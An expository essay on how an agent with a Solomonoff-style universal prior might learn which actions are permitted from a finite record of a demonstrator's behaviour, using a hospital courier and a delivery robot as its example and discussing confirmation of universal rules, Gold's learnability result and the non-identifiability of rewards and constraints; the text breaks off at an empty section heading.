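# What agents with universal priors learn about constraints from finite records of behaviour

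## Universal priors, behaviour records and constraints

A universal prior is a probability distribution over every explanation of some data that a computer program could express, with more weight on shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as part of a general theory for predicting the rest of a sequence from its beginning. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace it to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Occam's preference for the simplest. Solomonoff's prior combines the two, because every program that fits the data keeps some weight and shorter programs get more.

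An agent with a universal prior can learn from a record of someone's behaviour. Suppose the agent has to take over a job from a person whose work was recorded. It must work out which actions the job allows, or what the person was trying to achieve, including in situations that never came up while the person was working. The question of how far a universal prior helps with this shares its mathematics with an older puzzle in the philosophy of science. No finite number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, yet it seems reasonable to become more confident of it as more black ravens are observed.

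### A courier with ten doors

Suppose a courier carries blood samples around a hospital with ten doors. On each trip the courier observes the time, the destination and whether an alarm is ringing, then picks a door. Over 1,000 trips the courier uses only doors 1 to 4, and no alarm rings. A delivery robot then takes over, with the log of these trips but no rulebook. It must learn from the log which doors it may use, including when a fire alarm rings for the first time.

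The courier is the demonstrator, and the log is a behaviour record, the finite sequence of the demonstrator's observations and actions. A constraint is a rule that divides the available actions, given the history so far, into permitted and forbidden ones. The definition includes the history because permissions change with circumstances. Door 7 might be off limits on ordinary days but the proper exit in a fire, while door 2 might be a fire door that must stay shut once the alarm rings. The first alarm is an unprecedented event, meaning a condition that a program could check against the history and that the history has not yet met. A robot that wrongly treats door 7 as forbidden during a fire may get stuck in a burning corridor, and one that wrongly treats it as permitted on an ordinary day may enter an isolation ward.

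### Programs and the universal prior

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer if its input starts with a description of that computer. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine U print x and halt. A million zeros have a small K because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the sequence prints it. K is also defined for numbers and for rules; the K of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Choosing a different U changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can be large enough to matter for any finite record.

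Now drop the requirement that U halts. It reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes on another without ever erasing, possibly forever. Fill the program tape with fair coin flips. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x. A given program of length l turns up at the start of the tape with probability 2^-l, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x,

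where |p| is the length of p and the sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to one already in it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A program ten bits shorter than its rival counts 1,024 times as much.

A second definition looks quite different. List every hypothesis ν that assigns probabilities to sequences and that some program can approximate from below, by producing better and better lower bounds. Give each one the weight 2^-K(ν) and average:

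ξ(x) = the sum of 2^-K(ν) · ν(x) over all such ν.

This average is a mixture. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, note that it agrees with M up to a constant factor, and the courier's log helps show why. If we ignore the observations and suppose that the courier picks among the four doors without any pattern, each choice takes two bits to record. One kind of program that prints the log starts with the code for "pick one of doors 1 to 4", say 200 bits, followed by 2,000 bits of choices. Its weight in M is 2^-2200, which is the product of the rule's weight, 2^-200, and the probability that the rule gives to this particular log, 2^-2000. Troiani and Murfet use the term "samplers" for such programs, which read their code first and use the rest of the tape as random numbers.

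### Learning from the log

An agent with these weights learns by Bayes' rule. After seeing x, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(x)/ξ(x), so hypotheses that gave the data a higher probability gain on those that gave it a lower one. If the rule "pick any of the ten doors" is ten bits shorter than the 200-bit four-door rule, it starts with odds of about a thousand to one in its favour. But it gives the log of 1,000 trips a probability of 10^-1000, or about 2^-3322, while the four-door rule gives it 2^-2000. After those trips, the odds favour the four-door rule by a factor of about 2^1312.

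However, the rule "doors 1 to 4 until an alarm rings, and any door after that" gives the log exactly the same probability as the plain four-door rule, because no alarm rings in the log. If its program is 30 bits longer, the odds against it relative to the plain rule are about a billion to one both before the first trip and after the thousandth, since they depend only on the lengths of the two programs.

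A predictor that averages over all hypotheses by their current weights, in order to predict the demonstrator's next action, is a Bayesian imitator. The main fact in its favour is dominance. If μ is the true source of the data and some program computes it, then

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every x,

where w(μ) is the weight of μ at the start. The proof takes one line: the average contains the term on the right, and no other term is negative. M has the same property with a slightly different constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, turns the inequality into a guarantee about prediction. Charge a predictor −log2 q bits whenever something happens to which it had given probability q. On any sequence whatever, the mixture's total charge exceeds that of μ by at most −log2 w(μ) bits. If the shortest program for the courier's true policy takes 300 bits, the excess never passes 300 bits,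 however long the courier works.

That is a strong result, but it limits only the total loss. A predictor that gives the right door a probability of one in a million on the day of the alarm loses about 20 bits on that prediction, well below the limit of 300.

### Sequences that stop, and a prior nobody can compute

Some of the programs behind M print for a while and then run forever without printing anything more. One of them prints exactly the courier's 1,000 trips. It adds to the weight of the log but not to the weight of any continuation, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. A probability assignment that allows this is called a semimeasure. It requires ν(x) to be at least the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a, and the difference is the probability that x is printed and nothing follows.

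No algorithm can filter out all these programs, because none can tell in general which programs will stop producing output. Sterkenburg points out that including them lets a single program list all the hypotheses and gives the class a member that dominates every other, which is impossible for the computable hypotheses without a shortfall. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability either as the chance that the sequence ends or as ignorance about what follows, and they know of no strong argument that it tracks a real chance of ending. The choice affects claims about all future cases. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, count a sequence that stops as one in which all ravens are black, provided that no non-black raven appeared before the stop. By that convention, a courier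 who has used only doors 1 to 4 and never makes another trip counts as having kept to those doors.

M is incomputable. One can run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far, which gives rising lower bounds, but there is no way to know how far the latest bound is from the true value. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, and that Sterkenburg gives in short form, shows that no other method would work either. For any computable predictor of bits, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and the predictor never learns this sequence.

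Leike and Hutter therefore treat M as an ideal for practical learning algorithms to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this advice has much content, because any computable method counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine, and every approximation loses the guarantee that made M attractive. The objection is strong against anyone who uses a theorem about M to predict how an actual robot will behave. It is weaker against arguments from M's limits to the limits of practical learners. If the log leaves a question open even for an agent that can run every program, faster computers alone will not settle it.

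### Late dates with short names

Rules can change at a date. The rule "doors 1 to 4 until trip n, and any door after that" takes about K(n) more bits than the plain rule, because the program has to specify n. Some large numbers have short descriptions. Written in binary, 10^100 has 333 digits, but "ten to the power of a hundred" is shorter. Define m(t) as the smallest K(n) among all numbers n that are at least t, which is the number of bits needed to specify the simplest date from t onwards.

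The length m(t) of the shortest program that specifies a date after t grows without limit, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length and so only finitely many dates they can specify. But m(t) grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Let g be such a function, however slow, with whole-number values that never fall. For a given t, let n be the first number at which g exceeds g(t), so n is later than t. A program given only the value g(t) can find n by computing g(1), g(2) and so on until the result is larger than g(t). Writing down g(t) in a code that marks its own end takes roughly 2 log2 g(t) bits, and the instructions for g add a constant. So m(t) is at most about 2 log2 g(t) plus a constant, which is less than g(t) once t is large enough.

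Leike and Hutter note that the inverse of m is a version of the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number that a program of a given length can print before halting. They use m(t) to show that an agent's remaining doubt about an exceptionless rule shrinks no faster than 2^-m(t), up to a constant factor, so the agent approaches certainty extremely slowly.

### An agent that acts on the prior

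The agent described so far only observes, but AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. At each step an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history of actions, observations and rewards, and an environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. AIXI gives every environment ν that a program can approximate from below the weight 2^-K(ν), and follows the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, averaged over the environments by those weights. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the sum finite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)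 restates the result that AIXI may never come to act optimally if the universal prior is badly chosen.

Two features of AIXI matter for the robot. First, Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a Bayesian agent like AIXI learns to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, but that this does not extend to actions it never takes. Second, AIXI receives its reward as a number at every step, and Leike does not address where that number comes from. The courier's log contains no such numbers. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, but someone still has to supply the function.

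### Predictions, permissions and rewards

The simplest thing the robot could extract from the log is a prediction of the courier's actions, which gives a probability for each of the ten doors for every history. M supplies this prediction directly, and another trip by the courier would test it.

A set of permitted actions also depends on the history, but it only sorts the doors into allowed and forbidden, without specifying how often anyone uses them. The log is evidence about this set only under a further assumption, such as that the courier never breaks the rules. Even then, every set that includes doors 1 to 4 fits the log. Each of the other six doors may be allowed or forbidden, which leaves 64 possible sets, and more if the rules can vary with the time of day or with alarms. No entry labels a door "forbidden", however long the log gets. M is a distribution over sequences of observations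 and doors, so it assigns a probability to "the courier never uses door 7" but doesn't by itself assign one to "door 7 is forbidden". For that, the agent needs hypotheses that include the rule and connect it to what the courier does.

A reward function assigns a number to each course of events. Connecting those numbers to the log requires an assumption about how the courier chooses, for instance that the courier always takes the best available door. If doors 1 to 4 are the nearest, a reward for short walks explains the log even with all ten doors allowed. A large penalty on doors 5 to 10 explains it as well. Reward functions also rank the permitted doors against each other, which a constraint does not do. A large enough gain outweighs the penalty, whereas a constraint forbids a door whatever lies behind it.

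A robot that copies the courier can work from the prediction alone, but to look for better routes than the courier's, it also needs to know which doors it can use.

### The next trip, the next thousand, always

Claims about a constraint also vary in strength. The rule "only doors 1 to 4" might hold on the next trip, for a stated period such as the next 1,000 trips, or always. Only the last is a universal claim. It covers all cases, so a finite record can refute it with one counterexample but cannot prove it. It implies the weaker claims, so it cannot be more probable than they are.

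The probability that all future trips use one of the four doors can be much lower than the probability that the next trip does. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this difficulty with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the trips as independent draws with a fixed but unknown chance of a door outside the four, and starts with every value of that chance equally likely. After 1,000 trips without an exception, the rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, that the next trip conforms. The probability that the next 1,000 trips all conform is 1,001/2,001, or about 50%. For all future trips it is zero, however many conforming trips have been recorded. The universal prior M avoids this problem because it gives positive weight from the start to some programs that never print a door outside the four.

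Leike's thesis similarly distinguishes predicting the next symbol well from having accurate beliefs about the whole unseen sequence. Accurate beliefs imply good predictions, but not vice versa, and Leike argues that agents that make decisions need accurate beliefs.

A confident prediction about the next trip may reveal little about what the robot should do during a fire alarm. If an alarm rings on one trip in 2,000, the robot can be 99.9% confident that the four-door rule will hold on the next trip and still be certain that the rule fails whenever an alarm rings, because 99.9% confidence leaves room for one exception in 1,000. To act well in the fire, the robot needs the probability that door 7 is permitted given that the alarm is ringing, and the log contains no trips with an alarm.

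## The case that a finite record can confirm an exceptionless rule

No finite log can prove that the courier will always keep to doors 1 to 4. But Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that an agent with a universal prior can come as close to certainty as one likes, provided that the rule holds and the record keeps growing. Rathmanner and Hutter later expanded the argument for readers with less mathematics, and Li, in *How to confirm “all ravens are black”?*, restated it in the language of inductive logic. All three works start from a failure of older methods, which give an exceptionless rule zero probability before the first observation and can never raise it.

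### Where Laplace's zero comes from

Laplace's rule of succession never raises the probability of "always" above zero, however long the log gets, because the zero comes from the prior. The rule spreads the prior evenly over all values from 0 to 1 of θ, the unknown chance that a trip conforms. The probability of n conforming trips in a row is then the average of θ^n over those values, which is 1/(n+1). Dividing the value for n+k trips by the value for n gives

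P(the next k trips conform, given n that did) = (n+1)/(n+k+1),

which falls to zero as k grows. An even spread over a continuum gives every single value of θ a probability of zero, and that includes θ = 1, the value at which exceptions have no chance of occurring. Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there.

One could settle for "almost always" instead of "always". After n conforming trips, the probability that θ is at least 1−ε is 1−(1−ε)^(n+1). After the courier's log, an agent can be 99.996% confident that exceptions make up less than one trip in 100, and 63% confident that they make up less than one in 1,000. Hutter grants that settling for this is not unreasonable, but finds it unattractive. It is particularly unattractive for constraints, because a robot that makes 50 trips a day, with one exception per 1,000 trips, opens a forbidden door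 about every three weeks.

The problem remains even when the future is finite. If the job ends after 100,000 trips, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/100,001, or about 1%, that all of them conform. This probability gets close to one only when the log covers most of the job. Hutter objects that science doesn't work like this, since ornithologists have seen a tiny fraction of all ravens and still believe strongly that ravens are black. He uses the calculation to argue against the philosopher Patrick Maher, who claimed in 2004 that the axioms of probability alone could solve the problem.

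### Carnap's version

Rudolf Carnap, who developed inductive logic in the twentieth century, tried to obtain the prior from symmetry. Li describes two ways to apply the idea. An agent could give equal weight to every complete list of which trip used which door. There are 10^n such lists for n trips, and under this prior the next trip uses door 7 with a probability of one in ten whatever the log contains, so the agent never learns anything. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to every set of totals, such as "250 trips through each of doors 1 to 4 and none through the rest", and then to share that weight equally among the lists with those totals. With r categories, the probability that the next trip uses door j becomes

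(n_j + 1)/(n + r),

where n_j is the number of trips through door j so far.

For the courier's log, this gives a probability of 1,004/1,010, or 99.4%, that the next trip uses one of the four doors. The probability that the next thousand trips all do is only about 1.6%, though Laplace's rule gave 50% from the same log. The results differ because Carnap's function counts ten doors, while Laplace's rule counts two kinds of trip. Hutter regards this sensitivity to grouping as a serious defect. Only one prior in the standard symmetric family gives the same predictions however the doors are grouped, and after a single trip through door 3 it predicts door 3 with certainty.

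Carnap later generalised the formula to (n_j + λγ_j)/(n + λ), where γ_j is the initial probability of door j and a larger λ makes the agent slower to abandon it. He proved that, in a language with at least two predicates, this family contains every assignment of probabilities in which the order of the observations does not matter and the probability of a door depends only on its own count and the total. Li shows that every member of the family gives "all" a probability of zero. After n conforming trips, the chance of an exception on the next one is at least a constant divided by n + λ. Over an endless future those chances add up to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the probability of avoiding every exception falls to zero.

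Li points out that squaring the counts in the formula would fix this, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum. But the squared formula breaks Carnap's second condition and no longer follows observed frequencies. Li also rejects the first condition, because the order of events matters in the real world. A courier who goes through doors 1, 2, 3 and 4 in rotation produces the same totals as one who picks at random, so Carnap's agent would never detect the rotation.

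### Half the prior for "always"

A direct repair is to put half of the prior on θ = 1 and spread the other half evenly as before. The hypothesis "always" predicts n conforming trips with probability 1, and the spread-out half predicts them with probability 1/(n+1). By Bayes' rule, the probability of "always" after n conforming trips is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2(n+1))) = (n+1)/(n+2).

After the courier's log, the probability that the rule holds on every trip is 1,001/1,002, which is the figure Laplace's rule gave for the next trip alone. The probability of an exception on the next trip falls to 1/(n+2)², or about one in a million. If an exception does occur, it rules out "always", and the predictions go back to Laplace's. The initial weight on "always" need not be a half, and an agent that starts with one part in a thousand reaches about 50% after the same log.

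The repair looks ad hoc because someone has to decide in advance which hypotheses get their own share of the prior. Hutter notes that θ = 0 deserves one as much as θ = 1, and so do 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for a fair die. The courier's case also requires choosing a set of doors, and ten doors form 1,023 non-empty sets, even without considering times and alarms. A person who reads the log and then gives half of the prior to "always doors 1 to 4" uses the log twice, once to pick the hypothesis and once to confirm it.

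Hutter extends the list of special values to every value of θ that a program can compute. The result is a universal prior, which gives each of these values some weight and the simple ones more.

### How the universal prior confirms "always"

The universal prior gives the four-door rule a positive probability without anyone having to single it out. If a 200-bit program picks among doors 1 to 4 forever, the rule gets a weight of at least about 2^-200. Other programs that never print a door outside 1 to 4, such as one for the strict rotation, add to the rule's probability. Li's only condition for a positive probability is that at least one computable universe obeys the rule.

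The universal prior also deals with the double use of the log. A hypothesis's weight depends on the length of its program, not on whether anyone thought of it before or after seeing the data. Copying details from the log into a hypothesis makes its program longer and its weight lower. Regrouping the trips also does little harm if a short program converts one classification into the other, because the weights then change by at most a constant factor.

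From a positive starting point, Li's proof that the probability of "always" tends to one is short. Li first rescales M so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one, which never lowers the probability of any string. Let A_n be the claim that the first n trips conform. The probability of A_n falls as n grows, but it cannot fall below the probability of "always", and in the limit it equals it. Since "always" implies A_n,

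P(always, given A_n) = P(always)/P(A_n),

and this ratio tends to one. Under Laplace's rule the numerator is zero, so the same argument gives nothing.

The robot knows more than A_n, because its log also contains times, destinations and the order of the doors. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 covers this case. It applies when the agent's prior gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the true source μ. Dominance guarantees this, since M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ(x) for every x. With probability one under μ, the agent's beliefs about the entire future then converge to those of someone who knows μ and has seen the same history. If the courier's policy never uses another door, that person gives "always" a probability of one, so the agent's probability tends to one as well.

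The theorem puts no limit on how long the probability takes to pass 99%, and it can take very long. The probability also need not fall before an exception occurs. If the courier first uses door 7 on trip 5,000, the probability of "always" may be high until that trip, when it drops to zero.

### A limit on the total error

The limit that dominance puts on an agent's total loss also limits how much probability it can waste on wrong predictions. Suppose that the source is deterministic and has weight w, and let q_t be the probability that the agent gives to the actual symbol at step t just before it appears. The product of all the q's up to step n is the probability of the whole sequence, which dominance keeps at w or above. Since 1−q is never more than ln(1/q),

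(1−q_1) + … + (1−q_n) ≤ ln(1/q_1) + … + ln(1/q_n) = ln(1/(q_1 · … · q_n)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Each term on the left is the probability that the agent assigned to symbols that did not appear. With w = 2^-K, the upper bound is K ln 2, or about 0.69 K. If the shortest program for the source takes 300 bits, these probabilities add up to at most 208 over an infinite future, so almost all predictions must be nearly perfect.

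For a random source, Hutter proves the same limit on the distance between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities. The distance at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The expected total over all steps is at most ln(1/w), and the chance that the actual total exceeds ln(1/w) by 20 or more is below one in 22,000. A counting argument shows that no predictor can do much better on all sources, because a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable for most of them.

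Since a bound on total errors guarantees nothing about any single prediction, Hutter adds a bound on the errors still to come. After n observations, this bound depends on the number of bits needed to specify the source given those observations, plus K(n). His example is a sequence of identical million-bit pictures. The bound on the total would allow hundreds of thousands of errors, but after the first picture the program for the rest is just "repeat", and the bound on future errors shrinks to a small constant.

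Knowledge from outside the log has a similar effect. A robot that has read the hospital's fire regulations needs fewer extra bits to specify the courier's policy, and Hutter says such knowledge never worsens the bound by more than a constant. His argument therefore favours agents that bring a lot of background knowledge to a short log. He concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary without that knowledge, because they depend on the choice of universal machine.

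### Learning from permitted examples alone

The courier's log contains only doors that the courier used. Linguists have long studied the same situation in children, who hear many acceptable sentences and get little or no correction when they produce unacceptable ones. A child who adopts an overly permissive rule seems unable to correct it, because every sentence the child hears fits that rule. Some linguists concluded that the grammatical restrictions must be innate.

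E. Mark Gold formalised this worry in 1967. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* sets out his definitions. A language is a set of strings, and a presentation of it is an infinite sequence that contains every string of the language at least once and nothing else. A learner identifies the language in the limit if, on every presentation, its guess is correct from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

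In the proof, a teacher controls the order of the examples. The teacher repeats the strings of a small finite language until the learner guesses that language, then adds a string from the infinite language and repeats the larger set until the learner guesses that, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these sets, it has failed on a finite language. Otherwise, it changes its guess forever on a presentation of the infinite language.

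Gold's result does not apply to the courier's case if there are ten doors and the rule never varies. There are then only 1,023 candidate rules, and a robot that always guesses that the permitted doors are exactly those used so far will be right once every permitted door has been used. But permissions can depend on the time, the destination and everything that has happened before. The robot then has to learn a set of pairs, each a history and a door, and there is no limit to the number of pairs. Gold's result applies to any class of constraints that includes every finite set of such pairs and at least one infinite set.

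Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, reply that Gold asks too much by requiring learners to succeed on every presentation of a language, including ones designed to mislead. A child who has heard "went" countless times and never "goed" can reasonably conclude that "goed" is wrong. In Gold's framework that child fails, because there is a presentation of a language with both forms in which "goed" first appears after a billion cases of "went". Chater and Vitányi instead assume that a computable process with access to random numbers produces the sentences, and under that assumption the absence of a form counts as evidence against it.

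They also set the learner an easier goal. Gold's learner must find exactly the right set of strings, whereas theirs, which predicts with M, may disagree with its teachers about infinitely many sentences as long as hardly anyone would ever say them. It doesn't matter to a child whether a sentence of ten billion words is grammatical. This easier goal is less suitable for constraints, because people rarely encounter fires but a mistake about which door to use in one matters a great deal.

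Chater and Vitányi's main result limits overgeneralisation, which in the courier's case means giving probability to doors that the courier would never use. Let Δ_t be the probability that the agent gives to such doors on trip t. This leaves less probability for the doors that the courier does use. Even if the agent minimises the harm by scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor, it loses at least ln(1/(1−Δ_t)) ≥ Δ_t on that trip compared with someone who knows the policy. The expected loss over all trips is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, so the expected sum of the Δ_t is also at most K ln 2. They give the limit as K/ln 2, about twice as large, but the tighter figure follows from the steps of their proof. If K is 300 bits, the expected average of Δ_t over the first 100,000 trips is at most about 0.2%.

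An agent could also err by being too strict. M never gives zero probability to anything a computable source might produce, but the probability could be far too low. Chater and Vitányi show that the expected number of times the agent underestimates the probability of what happens by a factor of f or more is at most K/log2(f/e), for any f above e (about 2.72). With the same 300-bit source, the agent is expected to underestimate the probability of what the courier does by a factor of 1,000 or more on at most about 35 trips, however many trips the courier makes.

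*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) disputes how much of Gold's problem this removes. The result depends on a restriction to computable sources, and Gold had already obtained a similar positive result by restricting the presentations. The learner must also perform computations that no computer can. The paper argues that learning with limited time and data requires a restricted set of hypotheses.

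Chater and Vitányi describe their theorems as showing that the information is present in the sentences, and leave open whether a child or any other real learner can extract it. A later attempt to do without the uncomputable learner ran into difficulty. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) reported that a computable method could identify the exact probability distribution behind a language. The technical follow-up, *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013), thanks Laurent Bienvenu for finding an error in an earlier version, and Bienvenu and two colleagues later wrote *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*. The original result is enough to refute the claim that nobody could learn a restriction from permitted examples alone, but it offers little help in judging how well a particular robot would do.

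### What twenty trips can pay for

*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) explains how a learner can come to prefer a stricter rule even though every example also fits a looser one. English speakers shorten "is" in "he's taller than she is", but they don't say "he is taller than she's". A grammar with this restriction takes more bits to describe than one that allows the short form everywhere. But it encodes every sentence where the restriction applies in fewer bits, because it reserves no probability for a form that nobody uses. After enough sentences, these savings exceed the extra length of the grammar.

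The same calculation works for doors. Suppose the courier picks evenly among the permitted doors. On each trip, the hypothesis "four doors are permitted" gives the chosen door a probability of 1/4, and "all ten are permitted" gives it 1/10. Each trip therefore favours the four-door rule by 2.5 to 1, or about 1.32 bits (log2 2.5). Twenty trips favour it by about 91 million to 1, or 26 bits. This is enough to offset the four-door rule's lower prior probability if its program is up to 26 bits longer than the ten-door rule's. A list of which doors are open needs one bit per door, so eight trips would offset the list's ten bits.

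The number of trips needed to offset 26 bits of extra length depends heavily on the rival. The table shows this number for each rival if the courier keeps using doors 1 to 4 evenly.

| Rival to the four-door rule | Bits gained per trip | Trips needed for 26 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten doors, evenly | 1.32 | 20 |
| Any of doors 1 to 5, evenly | 0.32 | 81 |
| Doors 1 to 4, with door 5 once in 1,000 trips | 0.0014 | about 18,000 |
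| Doors 1 to 4 until an alarm rings, then any door | 0 | no number is enough |

The log quickly excludes loose rules whose exceptions would have appeared often. It is only weak evidence against a rule under which the courier would use the door once in a thousand trips. As before, a log without alarms is no evidence against the last rival.

Hsu and colleagues identify the same dependence in language. How much speech a child needs to hear to learn a restriction depends on its complexity, how often the forbidden form would otherwise appear, and how often the relevant context comes up. In 2010, Hsu and Chater used collections of adult speech and writing to approximate what a child hears, and estimated that an ideal learner would need from a few months to more than a lifetime, depending on the restriction.

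A gain of 26 bits is also small compared with the effect of the choice of programming language. Chater and Vitányi estimate that the descriptions of some common grammar formalisms differ in length by a few hundred bits, or a few thousand at most. That difference could reverse which rule is favoured after 20 trips. The full log of 1,000 trips supplies about 1,322 bits against the ten-door rule, enough to outweigh a difference of a few hundred bits but not several thousand.

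The calculation depends on the assumption that a courier with ten permitted doors would use all ten equally often rather than prefer the nearest four.

### What the truth and the new cases must be like

All these guarantees assume that the true source is among the agent's hypotheses. For a universal prior, this means that a program with a supply of random numbers could have produced the record. This is a weak assumption by the standards of statistics. Trips need not be independent, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the rules can even change partway through, as long as the change is part of the computable source. Hutter adds that even when the true source is not computable, M predicts almost as well as any computable mixture. Its expected extra loss is at most the length of the program for that mixture, times ln 2.

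The record must also be free of violations. Chater and Vitányi assume that the learner hears only grammatical sentences, though they note that real speech contains errors. If the courier broke the rules once and used door 7, "the courier never uses door 7" would be false, but door 7 might still be forbidden.

The assumption most likely to fail for the delivery robot is that new cases come from the process that made the record. Chater and Vitányi do consider a learner that moves from listening to speaking. As the record grows, the probability the learner gives to any fixed continuation approaches the true probability, as long as the true probability does not shrink towards zero. A robot that chose its next few doors by sampling from the agent's predictions would in this sense become hard to distinguish from the courier. Chater and Vitányi consider it a limited goal to blend in like this, because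 speakers usually want to express something of their own.

A robot that looks for better routes also has its own goal, and it will end up in places where the courier hardly ever went. Every bound on expected error weights a situation by how often the true source produces it. Suppose that the courier enters the basement on one trip in a million and that describing the source takes 300 bits. The bound of 208 then allows 208 basement visits on which the agent gives all its probability to doors that the courier would never use there. The courier would need about 208 million trips to make that many visits. A robot that goes down every day would make them in seven months, and the courier would not be there to show it the right door.

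## The case that behaviour leaves constraints and rewards undetermined

The courier never used doors 5 to 10 in 1,000 trips, but a ban is only one possible reason. Door 7 might be allowed but slower, or it might lead to a ward that never orders blood. The calculation in which each trip favoured the four-door rule by 2.5 to 1 left these possibilities out. If two explanations predict the same trips, recording more such trips cannot show which is correct. Some researchers argue that this problem would remain even if the agent could predict everything the courier would ever do.

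### A ban and a dislike that predict the same trips

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two paths that fits the hospital well. Suppose the quickest route to the laboratory goes through door 7 and is worth 10 points, and the next quickest goes through door 3 and is worth 9. The courier always takes door 3. Door 7 may be forbidden, or the courier may be allowed to use it but dislike it enough to take 1.5 points off that route, leaving it at 8.5. A courier who always picks the best available route takes door 3 in both cases.

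Each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to every trip in the log, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however long the log gets. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, as with the rule that lapses when an alarm rings.

The difference matters when the value of a route changes. Suppose building work slows the route through door 3 until it is worth only 8 points. The robot should still take door 3 if door 7 is forbidden, but it should switch to door 7 if the courier merely disliked that door, because door 7's 8.5 points are now more than door 3's 8.

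### An agent that is unsure what to value

An agent that can't tell a ban from a dislike could keep both in mind and weigh them when it acts. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind, the value learner. Dewey objected that agents built like AIXI maximise the reward they receive, which is not what people want from them. Dewey's agent has a probability distribution over many utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible history, and it picks the action a with the highest value of

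the sum over h of P(h | a) · [the sum over U of P(U | h) · U(h)].

Here h ranges over the complete histories that could result if the agent takes action a, each of which includes everything that has already happened. P(h | a) is the probability the agent assigns to h given that action, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given all the evidence in h.

A universal prior can supply the predictions and give each utility function U a starting weight of 2^-K(U). It doesn't determine how a history counts as evidence about U. Dewey claims that such an agent can learn any utility function, but only if its designers specify what counts as evidence.

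Suppose opening door 7 gains the robot one point if it is allowed and loses it 100 points if it is forbidden. If q is the probability of a ban, opening the door is worth (1−q) − 100q points on average, which is positive only if q is below 1/101. A robot that thinks a ban is as likely as not therefore stays out. But if both hypotheses predict the same trips, the log never changes q, so q depends only on the prior. If the program for "allowed" is seven bits shorter, the prior odds in its favour are 128 to 1, and the robot opens the door. Averaging over utility functions makes the agent cautious only if the prior gives a ban enough probability.

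### Every reward fits some planner

To learn a utility function from the log, the agent needs to know how a courier with a given goal would behave. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents this connection by a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the courier's skill, habits and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

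In this argument, the agent has much more than a log of the courier's trips. It knows the building and the courier's whole policy π, including what the courier would do in a fire, so it can predict every trip and would learn nothing more by watching. Even so, every reward function belongs to some pair of planner and reward function that is compatible with π, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

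That is unsurprising, since nothing limits how strange the planner can be. Armstrong and Mindermann use three planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate, to argue that a preference for short programs doesn't exclude strange planners.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the courier would do, 0 for anything else | Copy the courier, mistakes included |
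| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the courier would do, 0 for anything else | Anything the courier would not do |
| Indifferent: follows the courier's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

All three return the courier's exact policy. Reversing the signs in the same way leaves the policy unchanged for any pair, including the one that correctly describes the courier. Suppose the courier wants samples to arrive quickly, and usually finds the best way to achieve this but sometimes doesn't. A courier who wants samples to arrive late, and is bad at it in exactly the corresponding way, would make the same trips.

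The same construction works for constraints. One hypothesis is that the courier obeys a rule that forbids everything except what the courier does. Another is that the rule forbids only what the courier does, and the courier breaks it at every step. A third is that there are no rules and the courier just has fixed habits. The robot would never use door 7 under the first hypothesis, but it could under the other two.

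### Why simplicity does not exclude them

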